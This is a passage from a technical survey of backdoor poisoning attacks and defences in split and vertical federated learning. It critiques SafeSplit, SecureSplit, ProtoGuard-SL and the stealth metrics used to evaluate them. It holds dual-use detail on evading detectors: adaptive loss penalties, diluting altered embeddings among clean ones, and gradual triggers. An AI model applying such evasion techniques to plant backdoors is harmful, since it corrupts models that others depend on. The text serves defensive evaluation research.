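ProtoGuard-SL can't run on the server in U-shaped split learning, where the labels stay with the clients. In *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), the server examines how each client's turn changes the server's own layers (the "backbone") instead of examining individual embeddings.

In this version of the protocol, clients train one after another. When a client finishes, it passes the first and last layers to the next client, which continues from there. One malicious client can therefore contaminate every client that follows. The server also can't simply compare the clients' updates, because each client starts from a different model.

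SafeSplit stores the backbone after each of the last $N$ turns, where $N$ is the number of clients, and gives each stored version two scores:

- The **frequency score** uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a grid of numbers as a sum of wave patterns. The server computes $S_t = \mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1})$, the broad, slow-varying part of the change in the backbone $B$ during turn $t$. The score is the sum of the distances from $S_t$ to its $N/2+1$ closest counterparts.
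- The **rotation score** treats the backbone's parameters as points on a plane and finds their angles $\theta(t)$. The server computes how far the angles turned, $(\theta(t) - \theta(t-1))/2\pi$, and compares this with the other turns in the same way.

The server accepts a backbone only if it is among the $N/2+1$ lowest on both scores. If the latest backbone fails, the server goes back through earlier ones until it finds one that passes. The next client starts from that version and its corresponding first and last layers.

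Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned from honest clients, so planting one requires an unusually large change. In their main tests, two of ten clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor that made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds worked 59.3% of the time without a defence and never with SafeSplit. Accuracy on the main task fell from 66.6% to 62.7%. A backdoor triggered by a coloured rectangle worked 100% of the time without the defence and 0.3% with it.

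Unlike the SecureSplit tests, the SafeSplit tests include a run without an attacker. Main accuracy after 50 rounds was 69.3% without SafeSplit and 66.6% with it. The rule makes this kind of loss inherent because, with ten clients, only six backbones can pass each score, so at least four always fail. If all the clients are honest and their ranks are random, the latest turn fails a given score 40% of the time. If the two scores were also independent, it would fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Rieger and colleagues say that honest clients are excluded "only occasionally", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

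SafeSplit's running time grows in proportion to the number of clients. It also needs storage for copies of the backbone. The ResNet-18 used in these tests has about 11.2 million parameters, so ten copies take roughly 450 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

SafeSplit's adaptive tests go further than SecureSplit's. The attacker adds a penalty to its training loss to keep the frequency score, the rotation score, or both low. In some versions, the attacker also has the server's actual backbone, which it wouldn't normally have. SafeSplit reduced the backdoor's success to 0% each time. The attacker also tried to hide the backdoor in the client's last layers, which the server never sees, but this failed even without a defence.

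All the backdoors in these tests come from triggers in the clients' images, so the tests aren't direct evidence about altered embeddings, although the threat model lets clients change what they send. SafeSplit might catch an attack that alters embeddings, because the backbone also has to change to learn an embedding trigger. But the change might be smaller if the trigger is clean-label, because it doesn't contradict earlier training the way a mislabelled image does.

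Dou and colleagues later ran SafeSplit in the same setting, with ten clients, two of them malicious, and the attack from the original paper. ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% without a defence to 32% with SafeSplit and 4% with an adapted SecureSplit. They don't explain why SafeSplit did so much worse than in its original tests, where ASR was always below 5%.

SafeSplit also assumes that most clients are honest. *ZORRO* (2025) drops this assumption and moves the defence to the clients themselves. Each client checks its own training update for signs of a backdoor, using frequency patterns as SafeSplit does, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly. This cryptographic proof doesn't reveal the client's parameters. A malicious client has to expose its own update or leave the training. A valid proof establishes that the client ran this check, but not that its embeddings came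 from its real data.

### Detectors for split federated learning

In split federated learning, all clients have the same features, so the main server can meaningfully compare their embeddings. HealSplit, the 2025 defence by Xie and Lyu, links embeddings in a graph, flags samples that don't fit the structure around them, and generates substitutes for those samples. Like VFLIP, it detects the attack and repairs the data, but it does so during training.

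HealSplit's average performance across all the attacks it covers would be a poor guide to how well it handles altered embeddings, because a defence could do well on average by stopping label and parameter attacks while still missing most altered embeddings.

TOFD, the 2026 detector by Xie, Huang and Lyu, also filters embeddings in its first stages. Those stages would miss a client that corrupted only the bottom model it uploads.

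## How stealth is measured

Papers on representation-level attacks use "stealth" for four different claims: the attack leaves main accuracy almost unchanged, it alters few embeddings, the altered embeddings resemble clean ones, or a particular detector fails to find them. Only the last claim is about detection, and it holds only for the detector and settings tested. Papers often present the first three as evidence that an attack is hard to detect, but none of them implies it.

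An attack can barely change the main-task score and still be easy to detect. The attack by He and colleagues, for example, replaces whole embeddings. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, the main-task score was 76.38% with the attack and 76.47% without it, but they found that a server could easily detect the altered embeddings by flagging any whose size was above the 99th percentile for clean ones. Altering only a few embeddings doesn't hide an attack either if each one stands out. A range check would catch a single vector with an entry of 1,000 among 5,000 vectors whose entries stay below 5.

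How closely altered embeddings resemble clean ones depends on the metric. Suppose a coordinate is exactly zero for half of the customers, as can happen when a network ends with a ReLU. Adding 0.01 to that coordinate barely changes the embedding, but a server that counts exact zeros would detect that they had disappeared.

Few attacks try to control how closely their embeddings resemble normal ones. Of the nine that Zhao and colleagues compared, only VILLAIN and the attack by He and colleagues limit how far an embedding can move. *VTarbel* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for not accounting for the fact that the server can run an anomaly detector, which often finds their embeddings easily.

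### Change in main accuracy

One measure of stealth is the accuracy of a model trained without the attack minus the accuracy of one trained with it. A researcher can calculate this by training both models, but a server operator has only one model and has to guess what its accuracy would have been without an attack.

Small changes are also hard to measure. On ImageNette, Bai and colleagues report a standard deviation across runs of 4.35 points without VILLAIN and 2.93 with it. If each average covers five runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a true loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected.

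Accuracy can stay high despite serious damage when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers repaid, and a clean model correctly identifies all 900 and half of the 100 defaulters. Its accuracy is 95%. If an attack makes the model miss every defaulter, accuracy drops by only 5 points, but macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, drops from 82% to 47%. Zhao and colleagues use macro-F1 as their main-task score for this reason.

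By that measure, VILLAIN was far from stealthy on some datasets. On KUHAR, which has 18 classes, the score fell from 62.93% to 12.43%, while the attack success rate (ASR) was only 0.04%, so the attack damaged the model without planting a backdoor. On Vehicle, the score rose slightly, from 83.45% to 84.27%. A finding that an attack preserves accuracy is therefore specific to the dataset and training setup tested.

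### Poisoning rate and trigger magnitude

Poisoning rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Bai and colleagues divide the number of altered embeddings by the number the malicious client submits. Dou and colleagues divide by "the total training embeddings". If that means joined embeddings, one per sample, their 1% is the same as Bai and colleagues' 1%. If it counts every client's embeddings separately, a 1% rate means that one malicious client among four has altered 4% of its own.

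Even with the same denominator, the rate doesn't determine how hard detection is, because many detectors work on one batch at a time. Bai and colleagues used batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, so a 1% rate puts about one altered embedding in a batch, among roughly 13 samples of the target class. Dou and colleagues used batches of 5,000, where the same rate would put 50 altered embeddings among about 500 samples of that class. A server can estimate what is normal for a class much better from 500 samples than from 13.

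The rate also leaves out how long the attack lasts. Bai and colleagues report that the backdoor on CIFAR-10 became stable after five epochs, or about 2,500 altered embeddings with 50,000 training images. Dou and colleagues poisoned the last 40 of 120 rounds, which gives 2,000 altered embeddings if a round is one batch and 20,000 if it is a full pass through the data.

Trigger magnitude has a similar problem. VILLAIN multiplies its magnitude $\beta$ by $\delta$, the average standard deviation of the coordinates under the mask. Suppose the mask covers two coordinates, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.2. Then $\delta$ is 0.6, and a $\beta$ of 0.4 shifts each coordinate by 0.24. That is 0.24 standard deviations for the first coordinate but 1.2 for the second. Zhao and colleagues make the more general point that VILLAIN's trigger can push an embedding outside its normal distribution, even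 though the attack scales the trigger by standard deviations.

The trigger's length also depends on the number of altered coordinates, $m$. The length is $\beta\delta\sqrt{m}$, so a magnitude of 0.4 gives $1.6\delta$ over 16 coordinates and $3.2\delta$ over 64. If a paper states only the magnitude, readers cannot work out how far the embedding moves.

### Overlap in two-dimensional plots

Shui and colleagues support their claim that backdoors are stealthy with two-dimensional plots of embeddings, where altered and clean points overlap heavily. They don't name the plotting method. Overlap is weak evidence whatever the method, because reducing hundreds of coordinates to two discards most of the information. If altered embeddings differ from clean ones only in a third coordinate, a plot of the first two will show complete overlap.

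Principal component analysis, which is often used to plot representations, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A small trigger in a direction with little natural variation would not show up in the plot, even though a detector could easily find it.

Shui and colleagues' own defence describes each embedding by its similarity to every class, which clearly separates altered points from clean ones. The similarities come entirely from the embeddings and their labels, so the server already had the information that separates the two groups, even though the first set of plots didn't show it.

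UMAP distorts long distances, so a visible gap in a UMAP plot isn't conclusive either. A better check is to choose a dividing rule on one set of embeddings and count its errors on another.

### SecureSplit's separation ratio

Dou and colleagues use a number instead of a picture. They take 100 pairs of clean embeddings and 100 pairs with one clean and one altered embedding, and divide the average distances:

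$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{D_{\text{Poi}}}{D_{\text{Ben}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{Ben}}$ is the average distance between two clean embeddings, and $D_{\text{Poi}}$ is the average distance between a clean embedding and an altered one. A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that altered embeddings are hard to tell apart from clean ones. An advantage of the ratio is that units cancel, so multiplying every embedding by 10 doesn't change it.

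But a server may be able to detect every altered embedding even when the ratio is 1. Suppose an embedding is a single number, clean values are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and altered values are always 0. Two random clean values are 0 apart half the time and 2 apart the other half, so their average distance is 1. A clean value and an altered value are always 1 apart. The ratio is therefore 1, but the server can identify every altered value by checking whether it is 0.

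A high ratio doesn't guarantee detection either. If nine of ten altered embeddings are identical to clean ones and the tenth is extremely far from them, the average distance will be large, but a detector can reliably catch only the tenth.

The ratio can also rise without any gain in separation. If the clean values are 0 and 1 and the altered value is 3, the clean values are 1 apart and the altered value is on average 2.5 from them, so the ratio is 2.5. Cubing all the values gives 0, 1 and 27, and the ratio becomes 26.5. In both cases, a threshold can separate the clean values from the altered one perfectly.

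Dou and colleagues use the ratio to justify SecureSplit's compression and expansion steps. The ratio rose moderately after compression and a lot after expansion, but some of that rise may only reflect stretched distances. They note that ordinary clustering remains ineffective on the expanded embeddings despite the high ratio. The fall in ASR when they add the expansion step is better evidence.

The ratio is also imprecise for small triggers. In the earlier 64-coordinate example, where the trigger shifts 32 coordinates by 0.4 standard deviations, the ratio would be about 1.02. With 100 pairs of each kind, its standard error would be about 0.013, more than half the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1.

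### A score based on extreme values

Zhao and colleagues argue that a measure of stealth should use what the defender knows, while remaining something that the attacker can also calculate. Their score starts from the largest absolute value in an embedding, $r(x)$. They find the share of clean training embeddings whose largest value is no greater than this, $F(r(x))$, and calculate

$$S(x) = \min\bigl(1,\; 2\,(1 - F(r(x)))\bigr).$$

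An embedding at or below the median scores 1, one at the 90th percentile scores 0.2, and one at the 99th percentile scores 0.02. The "oracle" version compares an embedding only with clean embeddings from the same class. The label-free version uses embeddings from all classes, so a server can also run it at prediction time.

The score is easy to interpret, and a low score is good evidence that an embedding is unusual. A high score is much weaker evidence that an embedding is normal, because a trigger that changes only coordinates with small values may leave the largest value, and therefore the score, unchanged in every altered embedding.

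The score also treats each client separately. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a server could find altered embeddings more easily by checking whether the clients' embeddings agree. Their finding that effective attacks are easy to detect is therefore better supported than the inference that an attack with a good score would be hard to detect.

### The limit set by total variation distance

Each of these measures looks at one feature of the embeddings. Total variation distance covers every possible feature. If $P$ is the distribution of clean embeddings and $Q$ that of altered ones, it is

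$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|,$$

where $A$ can be any set of embeddings. A detector is a choice of $A$, the set that it flags. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of altered embeddings it flags, is $Q(A)$. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean embeddings it wrongly flags, is $P(A)$. So for any test on one embedding,

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

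Suppose an embedding can only be low, medium or high, with these probabilities:

| Value | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 30% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.1. A server that flags every high value has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%, and no other rule has a larger gap between the two. If the server can accept an FPR of only 5%, the total variation distance limits its TPR to at most 15%, but the best it can achieve here is 7.5%, by flagging a random quarter of the high values.

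An attacker who could prove that the distance was small would therefore have a guarantee against every detector of single embeddings, including those not yet invented. Estimating the distance is very hard, because embeddings have many coordinates and the attacker has few samples relative to the number of possible differences. A detector's results give only a lower bound. A TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% mean that the distance is at least 0.6, but a detector's failure doesn't show that the distance is small.

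The distance also has to cover everything the server sees. Suppose the bank's and the insurer's embeddings can each be A or B, both equally common, and the two agree for 90% of honest customers. An attacker at the insurer sends A or B at random. The insurer's embeddings still have the same distribution as honest ones, so the distance between them is zero and no test on them alone can detect the attack. But they agree with the bank's only half the time, so the distance between the clean and altered pairs is 0.4. VFLIP uses this agreement between clients as evidence.

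The limit also constrains the attacker, because the top model is itself a rule that sorts embeddings, and a backdoor has to change its prediction. If the model classifies 10% of customers who defaulted as "will repay" without the trigger and 90% with it, the distance between their joined embeddings with and without the trigger must be at least 0.8, whatever trigger the attacker chooses.

The server can't apply that comparison directly at prediction time, because it doesn't know who will default. A triggered defaulter may look like an ordinary customer who repaid. So an effective backdoor can be easy to detect for someone who knows the true class but hard to detect otherwise. This partly supports Zhao and colleagues' oracle results, but it guarantees only that some test would work, not that a test of the largest value would.

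### What repeated observations give the server

The limit applies to one embedding, and a server receives thousands. If $n$ independent embeddings are either all clean or all altered, the distance between the two cases is at least

$$1 - (1 - \mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}.$$

If the distance is 0.1 for one embedding, it is at least 0.39 for 100 embeddings and at least 0.99 for 1,000. From the table above, a server would expect 80 high values among 400 clean embeddings, with a standard deviation of 8. It would expect 120 among 400 altered embeddings, which is five standard deviations more.

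An attacker can slow this down by mixing altered embeddings with clean ones. If it alters 10% of a class, the share of high values rises only from 20% to 21%. The server needs about 14,400 independent samples from the class for this increase to reach three standard deviations, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. If the server tests all ten classes together, the altered share falls to 1% and the server needs about 1.4 million samples. Altering fewer embeddings makes the attack much harder to detect with this kind of test, but it also gives the attacker fewer chances to train the top model to respond to the trigger.

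Because the same customers return in every epoch, the server can also compare each customer's embedding with that customer's past embeddings, as Bai and colleagues suggest. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across customers, but late in training any one customer's value typically changes by only 0.1 between epochs. A shift of 0.4 would be unremarkable given the variation across customers, but it would be four times the customer's usual change.

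VILLAIN would have trouble avoiding this comparison, because its attacker has to send honest embeddings while it infers labels, which would give the server clean records of the same customers. The attacker could respond by introducing the trigger gradually, and honest embeddings may change too much early in training for the comparison to help. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility against VILLAIN.

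### Silent Poisoning's statistical consistency

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Poisoning*, build stealth into the attack's objective and propose two backdoor attacks on vertical federated learning. The first makes small changes to the client's inputs using the gradients the server returns, without training a substitute for the server's model. The second moves the client's embeddings towards those of the target class, so it is a representation-level attack.

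Both attacks include a penalty for being conspicuous, and a measure of "statistical consistency" guides the trade-off between effectiveness and detectability. A generic objective of this type is

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\, D(\text{altered}, \text{clean}),$$

where $D$ measures how far the altered embeddings depart from clean ones and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues report high success rates and attacks that are difficult to detect.

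The protection such a penalty gives depends on what $D$ compares. Matching means and variances, for example, isn't enough. Suppose clean values are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and altered values are 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or +2 with equal probability. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but they share no values, so a server could separate them perfectly.

A client also can't compare its embeddings with the other clients', because it never sees theirs. If it moves a defaulter's embedding towards those of customers who repaid, the result may look normal on its own but still conflict with the bank's embedding of the same person. Once an attack has optimised a measure, a good score on it isn't independent evidence of stealth. A detector that uses different information would be a stronger test.

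### From detection rates to false alarms

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common altered embeddings are, as well as on its TPR and FPR. In a batch of 5,000 embeddings with a poisoning rate of 1%, 50 are altered and 4,950 are clean. A detector that catches 90% of the altered embeddings and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones gives 45 true alarms and about 248 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

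The detector would need an FPR of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct, and 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common altered embeddings are.

Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the server does with flagged samples. If it discards them during training, it loses 5% of its clean data and keeps 5 altered embeddings among about 4,700. This reduces the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1%, below the lowest rate that Bai and colleagues tested (0.5%), so discarding them could be worthwhile. If the server instead accuses the insurer of fraud over each flag, it will usually be wrong. False alarms could outnumber real triggers by even more at prediction time. If one query in 10,000 carries a trigger, the same detector raises about 500 false alarms for each triggered query.

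Dou et al. and Shui et al. evaluate their defences by main accuracy and ASR but don't report TPR or FPR. For ProtoGuard-SL, these rates can be partly worked out from its formula. In a batch of 5,000 with ten equal classes, the default threshold discards 249 of the 500 samples in each class. If the 5% poisoning rate applies to all embeddings, 250 samples of the target class carry the trigger. At best, all 249 samples discarded from that class are altered, which gives a TPR of almost 100%. But the server also discards 2,241 clean samples from the other nine classes, so the FPR is 47% and only a tenth of the discarded samples are altered.

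ASR is a poor substitute for these rates because it also falls when a defence ruins the model. Zhao and colleagues found that the main-task score on KUHAR fell from 62.81% to 0.31% under VFLIP. Judged by ASR alone, the defence looks almost perfect, because it reduced the average ASR from 20.48% to 6.18%, and by their definition a trigger with no effect has an average ASR of 5.56% on a dataset with 18 classes.

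### Three test settings for VILLAIN

The original paper and the papers on SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL all test VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, but with different settings:

| Setting | Bai and colleagues | Dou and colleagues | Shui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger magnitude | 0.4, times the average standard deviation | 4, no unit given | 1.0, no unit given |
| Poisoning rate | 1% of the malicious client's embeddings | 1% of total training embeddings | 5%, no denominator given |
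| Clients | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Batch size | 128 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bottom model | VGG16 | 4-layer fully connected | 4-layer fully connected |
| ASR without a defence | 98.68% | 76% | 92% |

The trigger magnitudes may not be on the same scale. Dou and colleagues describe theirs as "the coefficient of the backdoor trigger injected into the embedding layer", which could be VILLAIN's $\beta$. If so, their trigger shifts each coordinate ten times as far as VILLAIN's original trigger, and Shui and colleagues' trigger shifts it 2.5 times as far as the original. The coefficient could instead multiply a fixed pattern of ones and minus ones. A magnitude of 4 would then shift a coordinate by eight standard deviations if its standard deviation is 0.5, and by 0.4 standard deviations if it is 10.

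The results don't show whether the two papers' magnitude scales match. With four participants, Bai and colleagues still had an ASR of 98.57% at a magnitude of 0.4. If the scales matched, Dou and colleagues' much larger trigger would have produced a weaker backdoor at what seems to be the same poisoning rate. That would be surprising, since both papers report that a larger magnitude makes the attack stronger. But the two papers also used different bottom models, batch sizes and training schedules. Dou and colleagues divided the features among clients at random, while Bai and colleagues gave the attacker the middle share.

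The number of altered coordinates is also uncertain. Dou and colleagues take VILLAIN's trigger size from the *BadVFL* paper, whose trigger is a square of pixels. They don't explain how a size in pixels translates into a number of embedding coordinates.

These papers therefore don't show that SecureSplit withstands a trigger ten times as strong as VILLAIN's, or that VILLAIN lost 23 points of ASR because two more clients joined. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL both left 6% ASR on CIFAR-10, but that doesn't show they are equally good. Although Dou is an author of both papers, the ProtoGuard-SL experiments don't include SecureSplit. Comparing defences within one paper is safer, if the authors tuned each defence with equal care.

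VILLAIN's original settings also can't support a claim of stealth against these newer detectors. Dou and colleagues varied the trigger magnitude from 0.5 to 8 and found that SecureSplit kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% throughout. If their scale is the same as VILLAIN's, even their smallest trigger was larger than VILLAIN's default.

### What a sound test would report

Papers should report enough for a reader to reconstruct what the server received: the trigger's length in units of the clean embeddings' spread within the target class, the number of coordinates it covers, and the number of altered embeddings per batch, per class and over the whole attack. They should also state whether the detector can use one client's embeddings or all of them, and whether it has access to labels, past epochs or embeddings known to be clean. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every defence they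 tested that was designed for vertical federated learning relies, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings, which a server may have no way to obtain.

The most useful measure of detection is the true-positive rate (TPR) at a few low false-positive rates (FPRs), such as 1% and 0.1%, measured on embeddings that were not used to choose the threshold. Precise estimates of both rates require large samples. If a detector catches 45 of 50 altered embeddings, a 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from about 79% to 96%. An FPR of 0.1% produces only about five false alarms in 5,000 clean embeddings, so measuring it precisely requires many more clean embeddings.

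Evaluations should also run each defence without an attacker to measure how much the defence itself reduces accuracy. They should run each attack without a defence, at the same magnitude and poisoning rate, because a trigger that is too weak to work would fail even without a detector. Main-task results should include macro-F1 or accuracy for each class.

Results from a single finished model can mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested BAEVFL, an attack with triggers in the raw features, on the Vehicle dataset. Its ASR fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. Testing only the final model could therefore have given an ASR of either 100% or 0%, depending on when training stopped. Reporting the average and spread over several random seeds and the last few epochs would reveal this instability.

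For a defence that repairs triggered samples, Zhao and colleagues also measure utility recovery, the macro-F1 of its predictions on those samples. VFLMonitor, a 2025 detector for vertical federated learning, reduced ASR on Vehicle from 73.68% to 29.03%, but utility recovery was only 31.79%. The model may still misclassify a defaulter even when it no longer predicts the label the attacker wants.

The attacker in the test should know the detector and be free to change the trigger's direction, the choice of samples and the timing, whereas SecureSplit's adaptive attack changed only the trigger's size. The freer attacker would have to trade attack success rate against detection, so the natural result to publish is a curve showing the highest attack success rate the attacker can reach at each true positive rate, with the detector's false positive rate held fixed.
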